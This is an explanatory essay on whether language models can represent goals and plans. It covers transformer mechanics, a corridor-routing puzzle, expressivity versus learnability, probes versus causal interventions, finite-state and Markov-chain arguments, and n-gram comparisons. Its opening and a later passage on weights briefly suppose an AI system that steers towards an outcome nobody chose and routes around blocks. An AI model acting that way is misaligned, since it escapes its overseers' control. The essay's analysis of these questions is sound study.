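# Can language models represent goals and plans? What expressivity results show

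## What it means for a language model to represent a goal or a plan

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do the software agents that write code or browse the web. People describe these systems in terms of goals and plans, saying for example that an agent is trying to fix a bug and plans to run the tests first. Researchers disagree about whether such descriptions could ever be literally true.

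Some sceptics think a language model cannot have a goal because of how it is built. They see it as formally a finite-state machine (a device with finitely many internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them), an enormous table of word statistics, or a network that does a fixed amount of computation per word. Whether they are right depends partly on the machinery and partly on what they mean by "plan", "goal" and "can". The dispute matters for AI safety because a system that steers towards an outcome will tend to find another way there when someone blocks the first. This is useful in an assistant, but much less welcome if nobody chose the outcome.

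### How a language model produces text

Almost all current language models are *transformers*, a kind of neural network. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains layer by layer how they work. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it appears in the text. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and each layer outputs as many vectors as it takes in. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a *hidden state*.

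Inside a layer, an *attention* step moves information between positions. The network computes a query vector *q* and a key vector *k* at every position, scores each pair of positions by the scaled product *q·k*, and converts each position's scores into weights that add up to one. In a text-generating model, each position receives a weighted sum of vectors computed at itself and earlier positions. A *feed-forward* step then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run from input tokens to next-token probabilities is called a *forward pass*.

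A forward pass yields one token. Software picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from pass to pass. The text so far determines everything that one pass hands on to the next, including the hidden states of earlier positions, which software keeps in practice to avoid recomputing them. If a model writes out intermediate reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before its answer, that reasoning also becomes input to the later passes.

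Two limits follow from this design. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass can perform only a fixed number of *serial steps*, steps that cannot start until an earlier one has finished. A real model also has a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens it can take as input at once; Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example. Theorists often drop the second limit and allow inputs of any length.

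### A route through rooms

A small puzzle illustrates the difficulty. A prompt lists one-way corridors between numbered rooms in scrambled order, then names a goal room and a start room. The model must print a single token, the room to enter first. Suppose the corridors are 4→9, 1→7, 7→3 and 1→4, the goal is room 9 and the start is room 1. Room 1 has exits to rooms 4 and 7, and a solver has to trace the route to the goal to choose between them. It is easiest to work backwards. The corridor into room 9 comes from room 4, and a corridor leads from room 1 to room 4, so the answer is 4.

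If each branch is instead 16 corridors long, a solver who works back from the goal one corridor at a time needs fifteen look-ups to reach the room next to the start, and each look-up depends on the result of the one before. The model must complete all fifteen before it prints anything.

Three papers study nearly the same task. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, use prompts that list the connections, then the target, then the starting point. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, use star-shaped maps, in which several branches of equal length leave one centre. They ask only for the first step, because the rest of the branch is then easy to follow. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) likewise observes that, on star-shaped maps, a seemingly simple next-token prediction requires looking ahead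 along the whole branch.

### Plans and goals

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to achieve a goal. A language model's actions are tokens, so a *plan* is a written or internal state that lays out later actions and helps select the present one. *Latent planning* is planning in the model's hidden states, without writing the plan down.

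A network can behave correctly without a plan. If it saw only one building in training, it could memorise "for room 9, go to 4" and always print the right answer. Such a rule from situations to actions is a *stored policy*. The network learned it in training, so it doesn't need to search at run time. The puzzle guards against this by presenting a new building in each prompt, though how well this works depends on how much the buildings vary.

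Goals are harder to define. A useful proposal in *dxu's shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, is that a goal representation arises when it is easier to describe an outcome compactly than to state equivalent constraints on the paths that lead to it. In the puzzle, if every room had two exits, a walk of 16 corridors could go 2^16 = 65,536 ways, and a rule that sorted the good walks from the bad would be long and would change with every building. The goal "be in room 9" stays the same length however far away the room is. dxu's example of the opposite extreme is tic-tac-toe, which a player can play perfectly from a short set of local rules without search. dxu doesn't say where between these extremes it becomes easier to describe the outcome than the path. dxu expects real reasoners to mix rules of thumb with search, and would still call them goal-directed.

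A model can contain a compact description of an outcome without acting on it, so the definition also needs a causal condition. A *goal representation* is an internal state that specifies an outcome *and* makes the model choose actions that lead to it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) adds a requirement from cognitive science, that a goal combines flexibly with knowledge about the world. Psychologists test for this by teaching a rat to find water at one place in a maze and then moving the water. They credit the rat with a goal if it soon stops going to the old place, and with a habit if it keeps going. The equivalent for the puzzle is to rewire one corridor so that room 9 lies at the end of the other branch. If the model is pursuing the goal rather than following a memorised route, it should change its first step.

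The compact-outcome definition does not cover everything people call a goal. Abel and Ho give the example of running the Boston marathon without getting injured, where avoiding injury is as much a constraint on the path as a description of its end. They also report a theorem about reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that represents a goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each experience. The theorem says that every finite environment of the standard kind has some division of behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward based only on the most recent state can reproduce. Dxu's definition is best read as picking out the clearest cases of goals.

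*Context-dependent consequentialism*, another online dialogue, distinguishes a system that works towards one fixed goal in all contexts from one that can work capably towards goals but whose own goal, if it has one, may depend on the context. A model that solves the corridor puzzle is at most the second kind, since the prompt supplies the goal. Solving the puzzle is evidence that a network can use an outcome to guide what it does, but not that it has a goal of its own.

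Behaviour alone also doesn't always show which goal a model is pursuing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through small grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. These moves are consistent with either a weak second goal or a habit learned from games in which keys matter.

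### The doubt about a single forward pass

LessWrong contributors habryka and dxu discussed the proposal in a 2024 dialogue, *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*. Habryka objected that most kinds of search are recurrent, meaning that they repeat a step, each time on the result of the last, and that a transformer does not seem recurrent in the relevant way. Habryka could easily picture search over a whole written answer, but wrote, "I have trouble imagining it at the level of a forward pass".

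Dxu replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. In one forward pass, AlphaZero's network outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimate of how the game will end, but no sequence of later moves. However, the network was trained to match its move probabilities to the output of a tree search over 800 positions, so dxu supposed that its own computation must somehow take later moves into account. Dxu later argued more generally that although every forward pass takes constant time, that time may be enough for some search-like behaviour in a large enough model, if training rewards it.

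The general point is correct. A fixed number of layers limits how long a search can be, but it does not rule out search. The remark about AlphaZero was a conjecture about what happens inside a network, and confirming it would require examining the network. habryka did not really dispute the general point, and by the end of the conversation was willing to say that a single forward pass could do any task a human can do, if it were long enough, and that written reasoning is "plenty recurrent" for thought about long-term goals.

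A doubt about training remained. In *pretraining*, the stage in which a network learns to predict existing text, the network always receives the correct earlier tokens, never its own guesses. It is therefore not rewarded for printing a token that would make its later work easier, such as a reminder of the problem it is solving. The result, in the words of habryka, is a "1-token reasoner". A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that the error on a later token does adjust the computation at earlier positions, because attention links them, so pretraining can reward a hidden state for being useful many tokens later. In response, habryka accepted the correction but kept the narrower claim that pretraining doesn't reward the network for choosing tokens that help it later.

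Even that narrower claim describes only one stage of training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers and adjusts the weights to make good ones more likely. habryka expected optimisation over many tokens at once to produce "quite different cognition", and dxu later noted that the leading training methods had moved towards this kind of optimisation, with OpenAI's o1 as the main example. An argument from the myopia of next-token prediction therefore applies much less to current models, even if it held for those of early 2024.

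### Expressivity, learnability and use

"Can" may refer to what a transformer could compute or to what its training encourages, so it is easy to shift from one to the other without noticing. *Expressivity* concerns which functions an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. *Learnability* concerns which of those functions training finds. *Use* concerns what a given trained model does when it produces its answer. People often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

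Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every *k* ≥ 3 there is a *k*-layer transformer that can check, before each move, which exits lead to the target within 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps. With seven layers the limit is 17 steps, enough for the route of 16 corridors. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, so a given model with seven or more layers may not have them. The same paper's result about learning covers a two-layer network with a hand-built first layer and specially arranged training data, and that network explores the map by writing out one room after another. No proof of this kind has shown that training finds the look-ahead weights.

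The opposite mistake is to treat a failure of training as a limit of the architecture. As Xu and colleagues recount, Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024 that transformers with ordinary next-token training failed completely on star-shaped maps. A year later, Saparov and colleagues mixed short routes with long ones in the training data, and small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one forward pass, almost without error. The architecture was already capable of this, but the earlier training gave it less help. A network that sees only long routes gets no useful signal until it has every step right, whereas short routes let it learn the method gradually. Under the harsher regime, with one fixed length and no intermediate steps, the small transformer of Xu and colleagues reached only three steps.

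A high test score may not show which method a model has learned. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to report which points of a random 20-point network connect to which. The models were almost perfect on new random networks, but they got almost no networks entirely right when each consisted of two separate chains of ten points. Expressivity was not the obstacle, since the longest path in such a chain has nine links and the researchers prove that two layers of a simplified transformer can handle paths of up to nine links and no more. They attribute the failure to a shortcut based on counting links, which works in random networks because two points that each have many links are usually connected. When they restricted the training data to networks within the model's capacity, the model learned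 the real algorithm.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

To find out which method a model uses, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads some piece of information out of the model's hidden states. Probes find a great deal, and saying that a model "represents" all of it uses the word loosely. By that standard, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. They distinguish three kinds of state: those that merely carry information, those that carry it in a form other parts of the system could use, and those that affect what the system does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from the philosopher Harding that sets a causal condition like the third, requiring that the system use the information to perform the task.

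The distinction matters for goals because the prompt of the corridor puzzle contains the name of the goal room. A probe would very probably find "room 9" somewhere in the hidden states even if the model ignored the goal and picked an exit at random. Predicting future tokens from the hidden states doesn't show that a model is planning either. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the upcoming tokens of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the model isn't planning.

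An *intervention* goes further than a probe by changing a hidden state during a run and checking whether the output changes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used both methods on small networks that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the current nesting depth from the hidden states fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Yet erasing the directions that carried depth did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Cutting the one attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a randomly chosen link. The networks seem to have represented depth without using it.

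An appendix to the same paper shows that this reading is somewhat hasty. When Sharma and colleagues took the query and key vectors, from which attention computes its weights, and removed the directions their probes had identified, attention to the correct bracket collapsed. Some of the information that had seemed unused was apparently helping to direct attention, so an intervention that changes nothing may have been made in the wrong place.

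A model trained on ordinary text can also contain information without using it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo-2-1B, an open model, on predicting the output of a random process whose state is hidden. A probe accurately recovered the ideal running estimate of that state from the model, but replacing the model's internal vectors entirely had no effect on its predictions. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image-recognition transformers that count objects and found hidden states from which probes recovered little about the count, even though swapping those states changed the answer.

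The most informative experiment on the corridor puzzle would therefore be to swap hidden states in a model that prints the correct first step. The experimenter would find the states that seem to encode the goal room and replace them during the run with the states for a room at the end of the other branch. If the model then prints the first step towards the new room, and does so in buildings that were not in its training data, those states specify an outcome and select the action that leads to it.

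## The proof that a language model is a finite-state machine, and what it implies about goals

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a fixed context window is a finite-state machine. The proof is short, but it implies much less about goals and plans than some sceptics think. They believe it can show whether a model has goals without experiments that swap hidden states.

### Finite-state machines and Markov chains

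A turnstile is a finite-state machine with two states. A coin takes it from "locked" to "unlocked", and a push takes it back. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) turns such a machine into a language model by attaching a probability to each move. For each state, the probabilities of the moves out of it and the probability of stopping there add up to one. The machine produces text by moving from state to state at random and printing the symbol attached to each move.

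One of their examples has a vocabulary of three words, "large", "language" and "models", and its state is the last word printed. The probabilities are invented. "Large" opens a text with probability 0.4, "language" follows "large" with probability 0.4, "models" follows "language" with probability 0.4, and the text stops after "models" with probability 0.5. The machine prints "large language models" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.032. The machine is an *n-gram model* with *n* = 2. Such a model predicts the next token from the last *n* − 1 tokens, traditionally by counting what followed them in a collection of text. Every n-gram model is a finite-state machine, since there are finitely many strings of *n* − 1 tokens and each can serve as a state.

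A *Markov chain* is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one, however the process got there:

P(X*ₙ₊₁* = x | X*ₙ*, …, X₁) = P(X*ₙ₊₁* = x | X*ₙ*)

The chain can be written as a square table, the *transition matrix*, with a row for each present state, a column for each next state, and the probability of that transition in each cell.

Whether this process has memory depends on what counts as a state. The blog post *Transformers as Markov processes* compares two definitions for the same model. If a state is a single token, the next state depends on as many earlier states as fit in the window, but if a state is the whole string of tokens in the window, the next state depends only on the present one. People who call a language model a Markov chain usually mean the second definition, so the present state can contain an entire book chapter.

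### Turning text into states

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) gives the construction. For a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a context window of *K* tokens, each string of one to *K* tokens is a state, so the number of states is finite: T + T² + … + T^K. Each transition adds a new token to the end of the string and, if the window is already full, drops the oldest token. Its probability is the one the model assigns to that token given the current string, and all other transitions have probability zero. A forward pass has no input except the string, so the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, as a Markov chain requires.

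With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From the state "0" the model can move to "00" or "01", but not to "10". From "011", where the window is full, it drops the first 0 and moves to "110" or "111". Each of the 14 rows of the transition matrix has two nonzero cells, so 28 of the 196 cells are nonzero, or one in seven. The string never gets shorter, so once it reaches three tokens the model moves only among the eight three-token states. Zekri and colleagues trained a small model of this size on a sequence of 40 digits, then prompted it with every possible string and recorded the full matrix.

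The matrix for GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is too large to write down. The model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048 tokens, so there are roughly 10^9628 ways to fill the window. Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10^9632 and the training text at 5 × 10^11 tokens. The training text can therefore contain fewer than one in 10^9620 of the possible transitions, and the network computes probabilities for the rest without having been trained on them.

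Zekri and colleagues assume nothing about the inside of the network except that it ends by producing a probability for each token, so their theorem doesn't show how the network computes those probabilities. The same proof would work for a network that searched a hundred moves ahead before every token and for one that ignored everything but the last word.

One consequence of the construction sounds bad for goals. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain has a single long-run distribution over states, which doesn't depend on the prompt, so if a model runs for long enough, what it was asked to do no longer affects its output. How long that takes depends partly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The toy model took about 300 steps at the usual temperature of 1 and 30 steps at 2. At 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps.

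For a large model, the theorem guarantees nothing on any human timescale. After *n* tokens, the prompt's remaining influence on the probability of any state is at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), where ε is the smallest probability that any full window leads to any other in *K* steps. GPT-3 has 10^9628 full windows, and the probabilities of reaching them from a given window sum to at most 1, so ε is at most 10^−9628. The bound therefore stays close to 1 until the model has produced about 10^9631 tokens. A real model's prompt may well stop influencing its output after a few thousand tokens, but the theorem does not explain why.

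### The even process

A year earlier, the statistician Cosma Shalizi had described language models as Markov models in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). His example of what such a model cannot do is the *even process*, which has two states. In state A it tosses a coin and prints 0 or 1. If it prints 0 it stays in A, and if it prints 1 it moves to B. In state B it always prints 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length, and a string such as 010 never occurs.

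Predicting this process as well as possible requires remembering one bit, which records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If it is even, the process is in state A and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is odd, the process is in state B and the next symbol is certainly 1.

A model that sees only the last *k* symbols has no such bit, but it can usually compute the state by counting the 1s since the last 0. This fails only if all *k* symbols are 1s. With a fair coin and an even *k*, the probability of this is 2^(−*k*/2), because half of the *k* symbols came from state A and each of those needed the coin to land on 1. For *k* = 10 the probability is 1/32, and for *k* = 1000 it is 2^−500, or about 3 × 10^−151. Even when all *k* symbols are 1s, the model can predict fairly well by assigning a probability of two thirds to another 1.

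Shalizi says that predicting the even process needs one bit of persistent state, "which these machines just don't have". He is correct about exact equivalence, because a machine with two states reproduces the process perfectly and no finite window does, however long. The missing bit makes little practical difference for this process, and Shalizi says he has no idea what the limitation implies in practice.

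He also thinks that a Markov model could improve only by adding longer and longer contexts, "each as its own special rule", and would never switch to the simple two-state description. That is true of a model that stores a separate rule for each context. But a transformer's weights could encode one rule for all contexts, such as "find the last 0 and check whether its distance is even or odd", which applies the two-state description to whatever is in the window. We can't tell from the equivalence with a Markov chain which kind of rule a network has learned.

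Shalizi pairs the deflationary reaction "It's just a Markov model" with the astonished "You can do that with just a Markov model!?!!?!" He points out that decades of work on older Markov models of language produced nothing close to what current systems do.

### Arguments from the machine to the absence of goals

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the automated planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati takes the sceptical view. He calls language models "n-gram models on steroids" and describes GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, as roughly a 3001-gram model. He argues that principled reasoning often requires search, and that nothing in the way these models are trained or used suggests that they search. He thinks they do "approximate retrieval", rebuilding a plausible completion token by token from patterns in their training text.

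The slogan conflates two meanings of "n-gram model". In the formal sense, any model that looks at the last 3,000 tokens is a 3001-gram model, even if it runs an exhaustive search over those tokens before it answers. In the traditional sense, an n-gram model looks up counts. A table of counts for strings of 3,000 tokens would be useless, because almost every prompt of that length is new. As Shalizi notes, the network must therefore be doing some complicated smoothing across contexts. The "steroids" in the slogan stand for this smoothing, and the formal result doesn't explain how it works.

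Conversely, Cotterell and colleagues show that a single-layer transformer can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. They give it *n* − 1 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), one for each earlier position in the n-gram. When the model predicts token *t*, head *h* gives position *j* the score −|*t* − *h* − *j*|. This is zero at *j* = *t* − *h* and negative everywhere else, so the head picks out the token *h* places back. A transformer can therefore be equivalent to a lookup table of short contexts. To find out how close a trained model is to such a table, researchers have to compare its predictions with n-gram counts from real text.

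Kambhampati also has experimental evidence for his case. His group gave GPT-4 standard planning problems and found that its performance fell steeply when they disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that makes no difference to a conventional planning program. This is good evidence about how GPT-4 worked, but it concerns one model from 2023, whereas the formal argument is supposed to cover every model with a finite context window.

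Halvar Flake's *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on his blog ADD / XOR / ROL, describes language models without using n-grams. Flake pictures a text as a path through a space of word vectors. The model takes the last stretch of the path and picks the next point, as in the game Snake, where the head moves forward and the tail disappears. He calls this "a big recurrence equation" that produces words only when someone runs it. He thinks concepts like ethical constraints and the pursuit of goals do not apply to functions or other mathematical objects. He considers it no more sensible to ask whether a model will wake up than to ask a meteorologist whether a weather simulation will.

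A chess program is also a function, from positions to moves, and people predict its moves very well by supposing that it is trying to win. Flake has heard the related reply that a brain is just proteins and currents. He answers that human thought is poorly understood, and that he could not begin to estimate the probability that a person would produce a given sequence of words, whereas calculating it for a language model is trivial. He is right, but this is a difference in how easily we can calculate what a system will do, and we can also easily calculate the chess program's next move by running the program.

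Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, calls this kind of mistake the "re-description fallacy", a term borrowed from the philosophers Millière and Buckner. The fallacy is to argue that a system cannot have some capacity because a lower-level description of the system doesn't mention it. Klein points out that the argument undermines itself, because by the same reasoning computers don't do linear algebra either, since they are made of logic gates. An online essay, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, gives a similar example. The behaviour of the chess program Stockfish depends entirely on the processor it runs on, but studying the processor isn't necessarily a good way to understand Stockfish.

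Flake's comparison with the weather is more useful than his general point about functions because it suggests a test. A simulated storm doesn't move towards the coast to bring about what happens there, and if someone puts a mountain range in its way, it won't look for another route. Rewiring a corridor in the puzzle about rooms tests whether a language model is like the storm in this respect, and either result is possible even though the model is undoubtedly a function.

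Flake would like engineers to drop talk of goals and instead limit the probability that a model produces harmful sequences, though he concedes that nobody knows how to specify those sequences except by example. Talk of goals may be useful here, because "It is trying to get the password" covers an enormous number of different texts that no one could list. *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke's direct reply to Flake, makes much the same case for talk of personalities. Training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant by narrowing its output to what one personality might write, so a word like "obsequious" sums up a real difference between two models. However, Goedecke argues partly from convenience and partly from moral caution, which are reasons to speak this way but don't establish that the model contains a goal representation.

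Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2023), in *DeepThought*, argue that a language model's memory, a "finite and volatile state", cannot support agency or intrinsic motivation. The weights stay fixed after training, so the only state is the text in the context window, which starts empty in each new conversation. They list ten characteristics of agents and find that language models by themselves lack five: autonomy, goal-oriented behaviour, persistence, learning and intent.

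Finiteness cannot be the deciding factor here, even by Oliveira and colleagues' own reasoning. They propose a different architecture, with a working memory, a long-term memory and a supervisor module, and expect it to show properties akin to agency, but any computer that ran it would also have finite memory. Volatility is a more serious problem, since an agent that keeps losing its state cannot carry a project very far. But they accept that software which gives a language model a memory and a feedback loop with the outside world shows goal-oriented behaviour. Their remaining objections are that the software's goals come from outside or from random exploration, and that it lacks attention mechanisms and insight into its own thinking. The objection about where the goals come from is compatible with the system having goals.

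### An automaton behind the text

Klein suggests a milder version of the finite-state view, in which a transformer emulates an *automaton*, the kind of step-by-step machine described above, that could have produced its training text. An automaton passes through a sequence of states as it reads a string, and the transformer computes that sequence without taking the steps one at a time. Klein borrows the idea from Liu and colleagues, who in 2022 called these parallel calculations *shortcuts*. The simplest example is an automaton that goes to state A whenever it reads 0 and to state B whenever it reads 1. It needs *n* steps to read *n* symbols, but replacing every 0 with A and every 1 with B gives all its states in a single parallel step.

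On this picture, people and language models write similar text by different means. Klein thinks human language depends on structured formats such as trees, whose parts nest inside other parts, and that a transformer supports at most an ordered list. His main reason is that later tokens cannot affect what the network computed at earlier positions. In his example, "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but the hidden states at "fish" are the same in both because the sentences differ only after that word.

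Plans also often have a nested structure, with steps that serve subgoals that serve a goal, so one could extend the worry to them. Klein admits that the argument is not conclusive. A later position could in principle hold the whole structure built up so far, but he sees no obvious mechanism for a transformer to do this. His not seeing one is fairly weak evidence, because these networks hold hundreds or thousands of numbers at every position and researchers have only partly mapped how they work. Klein archived the paper as a draft he was not entirely happy with, though he stands by the general argument.

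Even if he is right, his view allows for goals. Much of the training text comes from people who were trying to get something done. An automaton continuing directions to the station must be in a different state from one continuing directions to the airport, or it would soon go wrong. These states may not be goals, but the automaton view allows a network to have and use them.

### Computers, tables and stored policies

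Every computer with bounded memory is a finite-state machine. A memory of *m* bits can be in at most 2^*m* states. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, that number has around 40 billion digits, while the number of ways to fill GPT-3's context window has fewer than ten thousand. The laptop can run a navigation program that stores a map and a destination, tries partial routes and keeps the best. The laptop's finite memory is not a reason to conclude that the program doesn't plan.

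The classic results about what finite-state machines cannot do concern inputs of unlimited length. One example is Noam Chomsky's argument that such machines cannot capture human grammar, which Klein notes does not apply to sentences that fit in a finite window. Similarly, no finite-state machine can find its way through buildings of every possible size, but neither can a laptop or, presumably, a person, if a brain can store only a limited amount.

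So a finite-state machine can plan, but it can also behave optimally without planning, which is the better point for the sceptic. A standard theorem covers decision problems with finitely many situations and actions, where an action's effect depends only on the present situation and the objective stays the same throughout. Every such problem has an optimal policy that is just a table giving an action for each situation. In the building from the corridor puzzle, with room 9 as the goal, the table lists "go to 4" for room 1 and "go to 9" for room 4. Somebody had to work backwards from room 9 to fill in the table, but a walker can then follow it without a map or any idea where the route leads.

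Such a table is a stored policy. Kambhampati describes something similar when he discusses *fine-tuning*, which here means further training on planning problems and their solutions. He expects fine-tuning may improve a model's answers, but says it only converts planning into retrieval from memory, as when a person practises a skill until it becomes automatic. If that is what happens, he is right not to call the result planning.

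But a table for one building doesn't work in another, and a table that covers many buildings quickly becomes enormous. Ten rooms allow 90 different one-way corridors, each present or absent, which makes 2^90 possible buildings, or about 10^27. With 90 choices of start and goal for each, a complete table has about 10^29 entries. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so a network of that size could not store every answer separately. If it gave the right first step for buildings drawn at random, it would have to work out the answers from the map, perhaps by search or by a shortcut like the link-counting rule that Ye and colleagues found in their small networks.

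In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block deliberately ignored such size limits and imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that sentence and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on. By construction, it talks as sensibly as a human for the whole hour, but it only looks things up. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

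Block's machine is a reason for caution about inferring from a well-made plan in a chatbot's output that the network planned. It is equally a problem for sceptics who argue that a system equivalent to a table cannot have plans. The transition matrix of Zekri and colleagues is a table of the same sort, but one could in principle write a similar table for a navigation program, or for a person's side of a conversation of limited length. If the existence of an equivalent table ruled out plans, it would rule them out for the navigation program and the person as well.

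Block's machine also shows a limit of behavioural tests. A large enough table would pass the test of the rewired corridor, because it would contain an entry for the rewired building. Only an examination of the internals would distinguish it from a planner. Changing one entry in the table changes the machine's answer to only one question, whereas changing the state that stores a planner's destination makes the planner head for the new place from every room in every building. Many decisions depend on the same goal representation, and an intervention can reveal this shared dependence when a record of inputs and outputs cannot.

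### What depends on the contents of the window

One objection still holds, which is that any goal guiding the model must come from its weights or from the text in the window. If two conversations begin differently but end up with exactly the same tokens in the window, the model gives the same probabilities for what comes next in both, because the weights are also the same.

This limits the goals that a model picks up along the way. If the instruction to reach room 9 scrolls out of the window and no later token bears any trace of it, the model cannot go on pursuing it. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* gives an example in which GPT-3's window is filled with 2,048 zeros. The most probable next token is another zero, and once the model adds it and the oldest zero drops out, the window is exactly as it was before. The model therefore cannot distinguish the 5,000th zero from the 3,000th, so it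 could not carry out a plan to stop at the 5,000th, although a program with a 13-bit counter could.

Because the text fixes a model's hidden states, the model also cannot make a random choice internally and remember the result. Any choice it makes without writing it down is one it would make again given the same text. Two copies of a model given the same text therefore cannot have different hidden goals until one of them writes a different token.

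Some philosophers and engineers would say that a goal held in the text is not the system's own. *Transforming Agency* (2024) describes language models as "purpose-structured and purpose-bounded" but devoid of purposefulness. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) similarly objects that the apparent goals of Generative Agents, a system that gives a language model a record of its past experience, come from the model's inferences over that record and not from persistent needs. Purposefulness and persistent needs are reasonable requirements for a theory of motivation, but they go beyond what representing a goal requires. A person who can no longer form new memories and relies on written notes still pursues the errand on today's note for as long as the note lasts.

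Software around a language model can save notes to a file and put them back in the window later, so the state of the whole system includes the file. Shalizi lists, without surprise, a 2023 paper by Dale Schuurmans showing that language models with added memory are computationally universal, meaning they can run any program if the memory is large enough. The window then still limits how much the model can consult at once, but it doesn't limit how long a goal can last.

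The weights matter more for safety. Oliveira and colleagues are right that weights which never change in use cannot store the state of a conversation, but a goal that never changes does not need to be part of that state. Clearing the conversation removes a goal that came from the text. But if training produced a tendency to steer towards some outcome whatever the conversation was about, that tendency would still be there in every new conversation.

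## How closely n-gram statistics match what trained models predict

In simple children's stories, a rule based on n-gram counts picks the same next token as a small transformer up to 79% of the time. This is limited evidence that language models only retrieve patterns from their training text, because the figure depends on choosing the best rule separately for every token, and the tokens that depend on a plan may be among the other 21%.

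### Building a rule from counts

An n-gram rule takes its probabilities from counts in a collection of text:

P(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

The formula is undefined for a context that never occurs in the collection, and most long contexts never do. The traditional remedy is *backoff*, which drops the earliest tokens until the remaining context occurs in the collection.

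*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) uses a more flexible set of rules. A rule can keep a context token, drop it, or average over it by accepting any token in its place. The table shows three such rules applied to the context "the tired dog", with invented counts.

| Rule | Text counted | slept | ran | barked | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every token | the tired dog | 6 of 8 (0.75) | 1 of 8 (0.125) | 1 of 8 (0.125) | slept |
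| Drop "tired" | the dog | 10 of 100 (0.10) | 50 of 100 (0.50) | 40 of 100 (0.40) | ran |
| Average over "tired" | the [any token] dog | 30 of 200 (0.15) | 80 of 200 (0.40) | 90 of 200 (0.45) | barked |

### A description chosen afterwards

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a 480-million-token collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. He tested it on 100 stories that were not in its training data, about 22,000 tokens. At each token, he compared the model's probabilities with those of several hundred rules, which use up to seven tokens of context, and kept the closest rule. The model and the chosen rule had the same top prediction for 78% or 79% of tokens, depending on how he measured closeness. For a model with 1.4 billion weights trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

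The small model correctly predicted the next token in the stories 69.6% of the time, and the n-gram rules matched the model's predictions more often than that. For instance, one story continues "Roxy loved to" with "climb", but both the model and the rule closest to it predicted "play".

Early in training, the model's predictions moved towards the rules in general. Later they moved away from rules that use four or fewer tokens of context, but kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven. Nguyen sees this as a kind of curriculum, in which more complex rules gradually replace simple ones.

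Nguyen calls the fit descriptive and not explanatory, because an explanation would let him predict which rule will match and why. The three rules in the table each predict a different word, so one of them would match whether the model favoured "slept", "ran" or "barked". Agreement on TinyStories was 57% when he used a single backoff rule throughout, 66% when he chose the best context length for each token, and 78% when he added rules that drop or average over tokens.

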